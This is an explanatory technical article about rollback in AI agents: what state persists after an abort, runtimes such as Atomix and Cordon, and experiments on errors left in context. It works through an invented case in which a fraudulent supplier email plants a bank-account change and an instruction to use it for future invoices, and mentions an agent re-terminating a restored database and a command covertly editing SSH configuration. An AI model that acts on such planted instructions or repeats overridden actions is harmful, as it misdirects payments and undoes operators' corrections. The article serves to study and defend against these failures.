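# Rollback in AI agents: why undoing an agent's actions does not undo what it has read and concluded

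## What state an agent carries and what a rollback is

Rollback is the return of a computer system, or part of one, to an earlier saved state. Databases have used it for decades to recover from operations that fail halfway. Developers now also apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as opening files, running commands, editing records and sending messages. When a user cancels a task or the agent makes a mistake, rollback software can restore the files and records that the agent changed. But the agent also read things and drew conclusions during that work, and these can remain in the text that the model receives at its next step, in a cache on the server that runs the model, or in notes that the agent saved for later. The agent may then keep acting on an email it read or a mistaken diagnosis it made during work that the user believes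 was undone.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a large language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a message for the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

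The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during this loop. Any information about the run therefore has to reach the model as input, which is called the context. If a test failed at step twelve, the model can take the failure into account at step thirteen because the harness put the test's output into the context. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire history with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex does not use the optional setting in OpenAI's interface that stores the earlier exchange on the server and lets the harness refer to it.

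Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*, analysed 665,186 requests from Claude and Codex coding sessions and found that the median prompt was about 132,000 tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the median prompt for one step of work was roughly as long as a novel.

Much of the text comes from the model. Codex includes earlier reasoning in later requests, partly in an encrypted form that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a procedure called compaction, and that list also contains an encrypted item. A harness would have no obvious way to find and remove one cancelled step from this condensed history.

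### Transactions, checkpoints and compensation

The vocabulary of rollback comes from database research. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described a transaction as a correct change of state that happens entirely or not at all and whose effects survive failures. *Transactions*, in the PostgreSQL database manual, gives the example of a bank payment, which changes the balances of customer accounts and the totals of their branches. A failure partway through must not leave only some of these figures changed. A transaction commits when it takes effect in full and aborts when it cancels all its changes. Other users of the database do not see its intermediate steps before it commits.

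Going back requires something to go back to. A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of the state at one moment, and a rollback returns that part to the checkpoint. How large the part is matters a great deal for agents. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, model an agent system as a set of components, P, each with a state that changes at its own pace: the conversation, the project files, a running tool, perhaps a second agent. A checkpoint covers some subset K of these components, and they call K its recovery boundary. After a rollback at time t the system consists of

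- the saved state of every component inside K,
- whatever state the components outside K happen to have, and
- the outside world, W, as it stands at time t.

The parts of this combination can come from different moments and may never exist together in any uninterrupted run. Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. A rollback might then restore the infected files but keep the agent's record of the scan. Both are genuine, but the record describes the cleaned files, so the agent may release the infected repository as verified.

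Restoring a saved copy does not reverse some actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them. Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing in the world. Creating a file can be reversed exactly by deleting it. Sending an email cannot, but the agent can send a correction. Similarly, it can cancel a booked ticket for a fee. Both are examples of compensation, a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it. For settled payments and unique data deleted without a backup, compensation is impossible or costs too much. Because of such cases, some runtimes hold back an agent's outgoing actions until the run commits.

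Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two layers, the world and the information the agent has accumulated. They hold that software can always roll back the second by truncating the context, and they conclude that an action which leaves the world unchanged never needs a rollback. But an agent that has read a false statement carries it into its next decision even though no file has changed. Truncation does not remove the statement if there is another copy outside the context, as there is in many agents.

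An agent may also abandon work that never failed. *Quine* (2026), which proposes running agents as operating-system processes, describes agents that explore several candidate futures from a common past, then commit some and drop others. A speculative run consists of steps like these, taken before anyone knows whether they will be wanted. The steps of any cancelled run, speculative or failed, form an abandoned branch. *Quine* also objects that ordinary rollback can remove too much, which is the opposite of the worry about leftovers. If software cannot revise the agent's information separately from the files, it must either discard both or reverse neither, and discarding both erases what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

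### The four stores

Locating what remains after a rollback requires a finer division than agent and world. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes four stores that an agent reads and writes.

The environment, or external state, is everything the agent acts on, such as files and processes for a coding agent, or web pages and browser sessions for a web agent. It also includes databases, accounts and delivered messages. The session history, or transcript, is the application's full record of one run. It exists outside the prompt, and the harness builds the prompt from it. The working context is the prompt the model uses at a given step, together with the KV cache that the inference server has computed from it.

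Persistent memory outlasts the run. Anthropic describes agents that regularly write notes to a file outside the context and load them again later, including after the harness has reset the context. An agent playing Pokémon used its notes to resume training sequences that took hours. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) distinguishes episodic agents, which discard what they gathered when the task ends, from always-on agents, which let it shape or even authorise later actions without any change to the model's weights. The paper surveys 435 works and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing or recovering it. It calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of that state.

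An agent's reasoning state consists of its working context and any memory it can retrieve. The term refers to stored information that influences the next output and implies nothing about inner experience.

Shah and Kathrotia add another store, for active approvals and the audit log, that the agent cannot modify and a rollback should leave alone. A rollback cuts back the transcript, so a system that kept its approvals there would lose track of which ones the agent had already used.

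### The KV cache

The cache needs a longer explanation, since it is the one store that holds no readable text. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The mechanism that brings the earlier tokens to bear is called attention. In every layer of the model, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under that entry. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. For the token at position t the result is

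oₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

where v₁ to vₜ are the values and a₁ to aₜ the weights. Suppose an account number appears early in the text and the model is now writing a payment instruction. The tokens of that number can receive large weights, and their values then flow into the output.

To predict the 1,001st token, the model needs the keys and values of the previous 1,000 tokens, and it already computed those of the first 999 when it predicted the 1,000th. *Caching*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used open-source model library, explains that the model need not compute them again because a later token never changes the representation of an earlier one. The server stores these keys and values in the KV cache. It can discard the queries because, as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) points out, an old query affects later predictions only through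 the keys and values. The cache takes up memory for every token in every layer, and each layer stores several keys and values per token because it runs several attention computations in parallel.

Caching is useful only because the stored keys and values have the same effect on the model's next output as the text in the prompt. This is true of an email's text even though nobody could open the cache and read the email there.

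Servers keep the cache after a request has finished. According to Fan and colleagues, common serving systems reuse it whenever a later request begins with the same tokens, which suits agents well because each of their prompts starts with a copy of the last. The server can reuse the cache only up to the point where the new prompt differs from the old one, so if the harness deletes an email from the prompt, the server recomputes everything after the deletion. Some applications instead hold on to a session's cache directly and send only the new text. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows that such an application can clear its transcript while the model still computes from the cancelled steps.

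### What restores each store

Products that advertise checkpoints differ widely in what they restore. Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems and describe five in detail. LangGraph, a framework that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, saves the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps, but not project files. When it resumes from an earlier checkpoint, it runs the later steps again, including their tool calls. CrewAI, which coordinates several agents with different roles, likewise saves task progress, outputs and the agents' memory. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, copies the project files before it changes them. Its rollback restores those files but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation, so if the cancelled work took several turns, the earlier ones remain. The coding agent Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history, or both. E2B saves a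 whole sandbox, an isolated machine with its files and running processes, and a developer can start a new sandbox from that snapshot. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the snapshot does not include the conversation.

None of these five checkpoints covers remote services, and the state that Wu and colleagues list for them does not include the inference server's cache. A user who presses "restore" may get old files with the current conversation in one of these products, and current files with an old conversation in another.

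For a complete rollback, Shah and Kathrotia require work on all four stores.

| Store | Who controls it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| External state | The agent changes it through tools; outside parties own part of it | File or sandbox snapshots and database aborts; compensation for effects that have left the system |
| Transcript | The harness | Removing the cancelled turns, or marking them so that the harness cannot load them again |
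| Working context with its KV cache | The harness builds the prompt; the operator of the inference server holds the cache | Rebuilding the prompt from the restored transcript, and rebuilding the cache or restoring a snapshot of it |
| Persistent memory | The agent writes it; the harness stores and loads it | Undoing the writes of the cancelled run |

The table lists two controllers for the working context, and they often belong to different companies. A firm that runs its own model can look up which cache belongs to which session, but a customer of a commercial model usually cannot. For that case, Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness either resend the whole prompt without relying on server-held state or put new text at the very start so that no stored prefix matches.

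### An invented example

In this invented example, a manufacturing firm uses an agent to handle correspondence with its suppliers. The firm's database lists a bank account ending in 4471 for one supplier, Marlow Packaging. The agent reads an email, apparently from Marlow, that gives a new account ending in 9026. It updates the database record with the new account and saves a note in its persistent memory that Marlow has moved to the account ending in 9026.

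The firm's rules require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details. Nobody has made the call, so a supervisor aborts the run, and the rollback software restores the record to 4471. No payment has gone out, so no compensating action is needed, and the abort has succeeded by the standards of a database.

Later, a user tells the agent to pay Marlow's latest invoice. The supplier record holds 4471. The email may still be in the transcript, and therefore in the context. Its keys and values may still be in the server's cache, and the note may still be in memory. Which account will the agent use?

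## How an agent's effects on the outside world are undone

In the Marlow example, the supervisor's abort only had to restore one database record. Many tasks change more than that. An agent that books a holiday might reserve a flight, a hotel and a car, then email a confirmation to the traveller. If the flight booking later fails, the software has to cancel the hotel and the car, but the email may already have arrived. Software that handles such a mix of effects is still uncommon. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed.

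### Sagas and compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga, a general method for long pieces of work. A saga consists of steps that each take effect immediately, and each step has a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. The reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened a customer account and placed an order through it, the software should cancel the order before it closes the account.

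Compensation often needs information that the original action destroys, such as the contents of a deleted database row. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by placing a proxy, which is a separate program, between the agent and the database. The proxy copies the affected rows, runs the agent's command, and records which rows the command touched. The database treats all three steps as one transaction, so the change cannot happen without the copy. To undo the command, the proxy writes the old values back and deletes any rows that the command added. It rejects commands that it cannot make reversible in this way.

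Other tools have no such general method, so someone has to decide which action compensates for which. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that SagaLLM, a saga system for agents, prompts a language model to find the compensating call and its inputs. A hallucination at that step could make the undo go wrong.

Once an email has been sent, even a correct compensation comes too late. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's actions, therefore has to hold the email back, and it needs a rule for when to send it.

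### How Atomix decides when an effect is final

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule. The paper's research prototype, also called Atomix, is about 2,000 lines of Python and sits between the harness and the tools. Every tool call passes through an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources the call touches, what kind of effect it has and, where possible, how to undo it. Calls that should succeed or fail together form a transaction.

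While the transaction is open, the agent calls tools as usual. Atomix records each resource that the calls read or may change, along with a sequence number called an epoch, which sets the order of the work. Once every call has returned, the harness seals the transaction. Nothing can join it after that, and Atomix aborts it if a late effect arrives. The sealed transaction waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished, then commits or aborts.

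The wait has a precise condition. Let R(T) be the set of resources that transaction T has read or may change, and let e(T) be the highest epoch recorded in T. For each resource r, the harness maintains a number called frontier(r). It may raise that number to e only when every transaction with an epoch below e that touches r has either committed or aborted. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

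Suppose one agent is cancelling a hotel reservation in a transaction with epoch 5, while another is changing the dates of the same reservation in a transaction with epoch 8. The second transaction needs a frontier of 8, and the harness cannot raise the frontier that far until the first transaction has finished. Atomix then compares version numbers. If the first agent did cancel the reservation, the second agent based its change on an outdated reading, so Atomix aborts the second transaction and schedules a retry.

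Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents that tried to cancel or modify the same retail order, with simulated pauses for planning. Locking the order only during each call allowed an average of 4.9 conflicts per run, while Atomix allowed none in 100 runs. A lock on the entire workflow was just as safe but made agents wait about 112 milliseconds on average.

What happens at commit or abort depends on the class of the effect.

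| Class | Examples | While the transaction is open | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | The tool runs at once and the agent receives the real result | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | Atomix postpones the call and returns an acknowledgment | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |
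| Irreversible-gated | Emails, money transfers, physical actions | Atomix holds the call and returns an acknowledgment that it is queued | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |

In the holiday example, the reservations are reversible and the confirmation email is irreversible-gated. If the flight step fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Effects in the reversible class are real from the moment of the call, so the hotel and anyone else outside Atomix can act on a reservation that Atomix later cancels. Compensation can also fail. Atomix therefore labels the effects of an abort, for example as clean, as leaked if an irreversible effect had already gone out, or as unresolved if a compensation failed. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made compensations fail in 600 trials. Atomix reported 557 as clean and 43 as unresolved, and both figures matched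 an independent check. A transaction with two held emails can also end half finished if the first goes out and the second keeps failing. No runtime can prevent this unless the email services offer a way to commit both together.

### Atomix under faults

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether an agent still finishes its work when its tools are unreliable. They ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop. The test harness randomly made some tool calls fail before they did anything, some time out, and some take effect twice. In the most awkward case, the call took effect but the reply got lost, so the agent received an error for a change that had happened. A run was a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray effects, duplicates or unfinished compensations.

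In a separate test, a workflow prepared a message to a real mail and webhook receiver, then had to abort without sending it for one of five reasons: a failed tool, a speculative branch that lost, an outdated reading, a veto from a final check, or a timeout. Each method went through 100 trials per reason. The paper names no language model for this test, which checks the runtime more than the agent.

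| Method | Clean success on τ-bench, 30% fault rate | Invalid messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No transaction | 0% | 500 |

Checkpoint replay restores the workflow's saved state and reruns the later steps. Try-confirm-cancel requires each tool to offer a provisional version of its action, which the software later confirms or cancels. The team built its own versions of all these methods into one harness instead of using the commercial products that rely on them.

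Each τ-bench percentage at this fault rate comes from 30 tasks, so Atomix's lead over checkpoint replay is a single task. In a larger comparison with 114 runs at a 10% fault rate, Atomix scored 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Atomix's large lead over the other methods depends on how the tools fail. When the only faults were lost replies, at a 10% rate, Atomix scored 63% and the agent without transactions 30%. When the only faults were duplicates, the agent without transactions did slightly better, with 73% against 67% for Atomix. When faults came in bursts that hit about 12% of calls, Atomix scored 67% and the agent without transactions 60%. Real outages may well resemble these bursts more than the independent faults of the main test.

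The differences between the methods are clearer in the message test. Saga compensation let an unwanted message go out in four of the five situations, because the tool sends it as soon as the agent makes the call. Checkpoint replay let one out after tool failures and timeouts, when it repeated the call. Atomix and two other methods let none out, and every method still delivered all 500 valid messages in a parallel test. The other two methods needed roughly 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

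The result of zero also depends on correct labels. When the team deliberately mislabeled the message, Atomix released 300 of the 500. Atomix also doesn't check on its own whether an action is valid. In one test it committed all 22 invalid actions, and it stopped all 22 once the team added a check before the commit.

### How Cordon checks the whole task

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) build their runtime around that kind of check. Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a Slack message for the team on call. Each action is reasonable by itself, but the key, or something derived from it, could pass from the log through the summary into the message. A check on single tool calls can easily miss this.

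Cordon intercepts each tool call before it runs and assigns it to a transaction that covers the whole task. It also records lineage, meaning which earlier inputs each result, file change or message derives from. For the outage, the record links the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message.

Changes to files go into shadow state, a separate version of the workspace. The agent's later reads use this version, so the agent can edit a program and test the edit without changing the real files. To run a command, Cordon copies the working folder, adds the pending changes, and executes the command in the copy, with network access off by default. It then collects whatever the command changed.

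Messages and other external actions go into an outbox, where each entry contains the recipient, the content, its lineage and the agent's authority to send it. Atomix would make a hotel reservation immediately and cancel it later if necessary, whereas Cordon's design delays external actions until the whole task has passed its check.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

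Here Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t, E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. A transaction can commit only if it satisfies the constraints in Cₜ, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse its local changes. One of the rules behind "valid" forbids any path in the lineage from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, even if the secret no longer appears word for word. Another forbids basing a sensitive local change on untrusted input without validation. A rule like that could have stopped the change to Marlow's account, since the agent's only basis for it was an unverified email.

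If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real workspace and sends the messages held in the outbox. If the check fails, Cordon discards the changes and the messages. Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record it and support a later action to offset its effects. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt never completed.

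For the main test, the team built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as a mass deletion or a secret that leaks through a command. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro inside a commercial product that the paper does not name. Without protection, it carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

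In one of these workflows, a helper command that looked routine secretly added data to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote access to a machine. Cordon found the change in shadow state and blocked it. The perfect score is somewhat less convincing because the same team designed both the rules and the risks, and attackers who know the rules may find effects that Cordon does not track. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, Cordon made no measurable difference to how many tasks the agent completed.

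Chen and colleagues also tested whether a task could continue after a rollback. In five scripted sequences, a bad step damaged the workspace and was then rolled back. Cordon passed all 15 resume checks. The restore and reset commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, passed none and left a median of 73 differences in the files, mainly because they ignore files that Git does not track. Git's reset followed by a cleanup passed 12, and failed where the bad step had changed file permissions. No language model took part, so the test does not show whether an agent would resume correctly when its context still describes the bad step.

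### What an abort leaves in the context

Both runtimes connect to the agent where it calls tools. Chen and colleagues state that their integration leaves the model loop unchanged. In Atomix, the agent receives the result of each call while the transaction is still open, and later receives a single outcome for the whole transaction. Atomix's abort procedure discards held calls, runs compensations and marks the transaction as aborted. Neither paper describes a step that removes the earlier results from the agent's context. The design implies that the context can contain statements the abort has made false, though neither team tested this.

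The hotel's confirmation is one such statement. It was true when the agent received it, but the booking no longer exists after the compensation, and the confirmation number may still be in the context. Another is the acknowledgment for the held email, which Atomix, rather than an email service, generated so that the agent could keep working. It was accurate while the email was waiting. After the abort, the email is no longer in the queue, but the text reporting it can remain in the context.

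Suppose the agent in the Marlow example had also emailed Marlow to confirm the new account. Atomix would have held the email, returned the acknowledgment to the agent, and discarded the email when the supervisor aborted the run. If a user then asks whether Marlow has heard from the firm, the agent may answer that a confirmation is on its way.

Atomix gives the agent some help by reporting the transaction's outcome. A capable model might infer from "aborted" that the email never went out. But the outcome applies to the whole transaction, so the model has to work out which earlier statements are now false. The abort cancelled the hotel booking but did not change the flight prices the agent looked up in the same transaction. The suspicious email from "Marlow" also remains, and is as unreliable as it was before the abort.

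Cordon's shadow state can cause the same mismatch as in Wu and colleagues' malware scan example. If an agent tests an edit in shadow state and Cordon then aborts the transaction, the test result in the agent's context describes a program that no longer exists. Cordon's lineage records where the result came from, but Cordon uses this record to decide what to release, not to clean up the agent's input.

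Mohammadi and colleagues measured what they call speculation contamination, which is what losing branches leave behind in a buffer, a file system, a database and a mailbox. Atomix scored zero. The measure would not count text that a losing branch left in the agent's context.

Zhai and colleagues' view that reading never needs a rollback resembles one in work on speculative execution. In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, Fareed (2026) permits a speculative step only if it has no side effects, repeating it leads to the same final state, or the software holds its effects until a commit. For a step that only reads, Fareed counts the wasted tokens as the only loss from a wrong guess. This is reasonable if the step is a separate model call whose output the software discards, but an agent that continues in the same context still has that output.

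Guo and colleagues warn that after a restore, the history of tool calls may describe effects that no longer exist, which can mislead the agent. They list Cordon as providing no consistency between the agent's context and its environment in their comparison of existing systems, which does not include Atomix.

One approach is to keep failed work out of the agent's later input. The data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) discards a failed step's file changes and keeps its intermediate context out of memory, but gives the next attempt the feedback from the failed check. Guo and colleagues' Planarian instead leaves the context as it is, because deleting the history would also delete evidence about what went wrong. It appends a notice that a rollback has taken place, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. An old booking confirmation,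 for example, stays in the context with a later notice that contradicts it, and the model has to give more weight to the notice.

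## Why information from an abandoned run keeps its influence

After the supervisor's abort, the database again lists Marlow's old account, but the model can find this out only through a tool call.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe an agent's choice of action as a draw from a probability distribution:

aₜ ~ π(· | g, hₜ, M)

Here g is the task, hₜ is the history of actions and tool results up to step t, and M is the agent's persistent memory. The policy π is the language model, which turns these inputs into a probability for each possible action. The state of the outside world, sₜ, is not an input.

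Suppose the cancelled branch began at step r. A rollback that restores only files and records takes the system from

(sₜ, hₜ, M) to (sᵣ, hₜ, M).

Neither hₜ nor M has changed, so the next action has the same distribution as before. The restoration can affect the agent's choices only after the agent looks at the restored world and the harness adds the result to the history. An agent that looks up Marlow's record before paying will read 4471. But its context will then contain both account numbers and an email explaining why 4471 is out of date, so the agent might reasonably conclude that the record needs correcting again.

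*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) describes a similar loop. After a brief network failure, an agent that manages cloud servers wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and terminates the database's container. An operator restores the container, but the agent's memory still lists the database as crashed, so the agent terminates it again. The paper offers this as an illustration, not an experiment. An agent could avoid the mistake by checking the database first.

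### When a rollback is complete

The formula suggests a criterion. A rollback is complete for the agent if its next decision has the same distribution as if the branch had never run. Let h′ and M′ be the history and memory after the rollback, and hᵣ and Mᵣ the history and memory at the moment the branch began. The condition is then

π(· | g, h′, M′, x) = π(· | g, hᵣ, Mᵣ, x) for every x,

where x is whatever the agent receives next, such as a request from a user. It has to hold for every x because leftover information can stay harmless for a long time. The note about Marlow's new account makes no difference when a user asks for a translation, but it can decide where the money goes when a user asks for a payment.

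A withdrawal can look successful and still fail this criterion. In one test from *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a user asks for a Saturday schedule that Sam can use to plan a car route, then adds a family member's medical appointment and withdraws it in the next message. The model GLM-5.2 keeps the appointment out of the schedule but opens its message to Sam by saying it will "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out". When the user excludes the appointment from the start, GLM-5.2 does not mention it. GPT-5.5 handles the withdrawal better, writing only that it will leave something off the schedule. This keeps the appointment private, but Sam can still tell that the user removed something.

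Zhang and Yang formulate the requirement on two levels, one for the state from which the model computes and one for what the agent does. Let L* be the transcript without the cancelled branch, and let κ(L*) be the keys and values that the model would compute by reading L* from the beginning. Let K′ be the keys and values it actually uses after the rollback. On the level of states, Zhang and Yang require

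K′ ≡ κ(L*).

On the level of effects, they require

f(K′, x) = f(κ(L*), x) for every x in X.

Here f(K, x) is the agent's action given state K and input x, for example the recipient it sends a confidential file to. X is the set of all inputs that call for such an action.

A model given the same input in the same state computes the same probabilities. Zhang and Yang also have the model always pick the most probable token, so chance can't cause differences in behavior. Matching behavior doesn't prove that two states are the same, however, because a model can carry leftover information without acting on it. In their experiment with a cache that still held a cancelled branch, three of seven models never acted on that branch.

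Tests of behaviour can therefore detect an incomplete rollback, but they cover too few of the inputs in X to prove that a rollback is complete. Zhang and Yang warn that a model's resistance can erode with the next prompt or round of training. Comparing states avoids this problem. If the prompt and the memory are identical to what they were when the branch began, and the server computes the cache from that prompt, the next decision has the right distribution for any model and any input. The memory needs a separate check because Zhang and Yang's definition does not cover notes that the agent loads later.

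*Quine* objects that a complete rollback also erases what the agent learned. A developer may therefore depart from the criterion on purpose and let the agent keep a lesson from the failed attempt. Any other departure from the criterion is still contamination.

### The agent as a reader of uncommitted data

Database researchers dealt with a similar problem decades ago. Suppose a transaction in a warehouse system raises the stock of a part from 0 to 500. Before it commits, a second transaction reads the 500 and accepts an order for 300. The first transaction then aborts because the delivery never arrived. The second has made a dirty read, meaning it read data that another transaction had written but not committed. If the database cancels only the first transaction, the firm has an order it cannot fill.

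*Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*, a 1987 textbook by Philip Bernstein, Vassos Hadzilacos and Nathan Goodman, sets out the standard rules for such cases. An execution is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction it has read from has committed. In the warehouse, the order would have to wait for the delivery to commit, and if the delivery aborts, the order must abort too. A third transaction that has read the order and booked a lorry for it must also abort. This chain is called a cascading abort. A database can avoid it with a stricter rule that lets transactions read only committed data from one another.

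A transaction may always read its own uncommitted changes, as agents do under both Atomix and Cordon. But the agent continues after the transaction aborts, and it starts its next task with the same history. In database terms, the next task is a second transaction that has read from the aborted one. By the rule of recoverability, the abort should therefore extend to the agent's history and memory.

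Rollback should also cover whatever the agent derived from the information it read during the abandoned run. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) considers a chatbot whose context holds only the most recent messages. The user gives a location in message 1. Message 1 is in the context when the chatbot writes message 4, and message 4 is in the context when it writes message 8. Message 8 can therefore reveal the location even though message 1 is no longer in the context. The paper takes a strict approach and treats all messages connected in this way as potentially containing the information.

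*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* proposes a narrower cascade. It keeps a graph of which beliefs the agent derived from which, and removes a false belief along with everything derived from it. The strict approach will delete a lot of harmless text. The narrower one deletes less, but it needs an accurate graph, which a language model does not automatically produce. Any word the model writes can depend on any earlier word in its context.

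The comparison with databases fails when what the agent read is still true. A database can abort every transaction that read from a cancelled one because it can run them again. An agent may have learned during the cancelled run that the supplier database rejects changes without a reason code. That is still true after the abort, and if the harness deletes this information, the agent has to learn it again, perhaps through another failed attempt.

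Database theory also doesn't cover some of the most dangerous text. A dirty read involves data that the aborted transaction wrote. The changed supplier record fits that description, but the email from "Marlow" does not, because it was in the inbox before the run started and is still there after the abort. The rules only protect readers from data that a transaction later withdraws, so they allow the agent to read the email even though it contains a lie.

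### Four kinds of carry-over

The information that remains after an abort falls into four kinds, which call for different treatment.

| What remains | Example from the cancelled Marlow run | Status after the abort |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the restoration made false | "The supplier record now lists account 9026." | True during the run, but the record lists 4471 again |
| Plans and assumptions built on such claims | "The bank details are up to date, so the invoice can go out without another check." | Without a basis |
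| Instructions planted by a third party | A line in the email: "Please use the new account for all future invoices." | As untrustworthy as before |
| Facts that remain true | "The supplier database rejects changes without a reason code." | Still true and useful |

Claims about the restored state are the easiest to correct, because the agent can look up the record again. Assumptions are harder to find. The sentence about the invoice contains no account number, so a search of the transcript for 9026 would miss it, and rereading the record would not contradict it. Some assumptions are never written as sentences. If the agent has ticked off "verify bank details" on its to-do list, the item stays ticked after the abort.

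Checking the database does not expose a planted instruction, because the instruction is not about the restored state. It may look like an ordinary fact, such as "Our bank details have changed", and the agent might keep it alongside the useful fact about reason codes.

One line of text can also contain several kinds of information. The tool result "Update accepted with reason code 12, account now 9026" shows that the tool accepts reason code 12, which remains true after the abort, and that the account is now 9026, which does not. Yu and colleagues propose treating observations that depended on a cancelled action as historical evidence that the agent must verify again. This preserves the fact about the tool without presenting the outdated account information as current.

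### Experiments with errors left in the text

Several experiments measure how strongly old errors in the context affect a model, though none includes a rollback. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one error did not automatically cause the next.

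Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so context length was not their main problem, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to predict likely text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. They also report the effect in more realistic agent benchmarks. If they are right, a failed branch could make an agent less reliable on its next task even if the two tasks are unrelated.

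Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This matters because many current agents use reasoning models. But the team inspected the reasoning and found that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent often has to refer back, because it needs its history to know what it has already done. For models without this kind of reasoning, removing the old history reduced the effect, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

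*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models on an easier task, a counter that rises by one at each step. The models succeeded with the counter where they had failed with the running total, which suggests that the difficulty of each step matters a lot. No one appears to have published a repeat of the injected-error experiment with the leading models of 2026.

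Evidence from conversations suggests something similar but is harder to interpret. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving a model a complete instruction at once with revealing it piece by piece over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was revealed piece by piece. They conclude that a model which takes a wrong turn in a conversation does not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Laban and Hayashi's comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because it changes both when the model receives the information and what its own replies add to the context.

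Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of the model's earlier replies. They took finished conversations of this type, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again. They tested five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample of 264, it rose by 0.069 with "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 with neutral text as long as the original replies, so the gain did not come from a shorter context.

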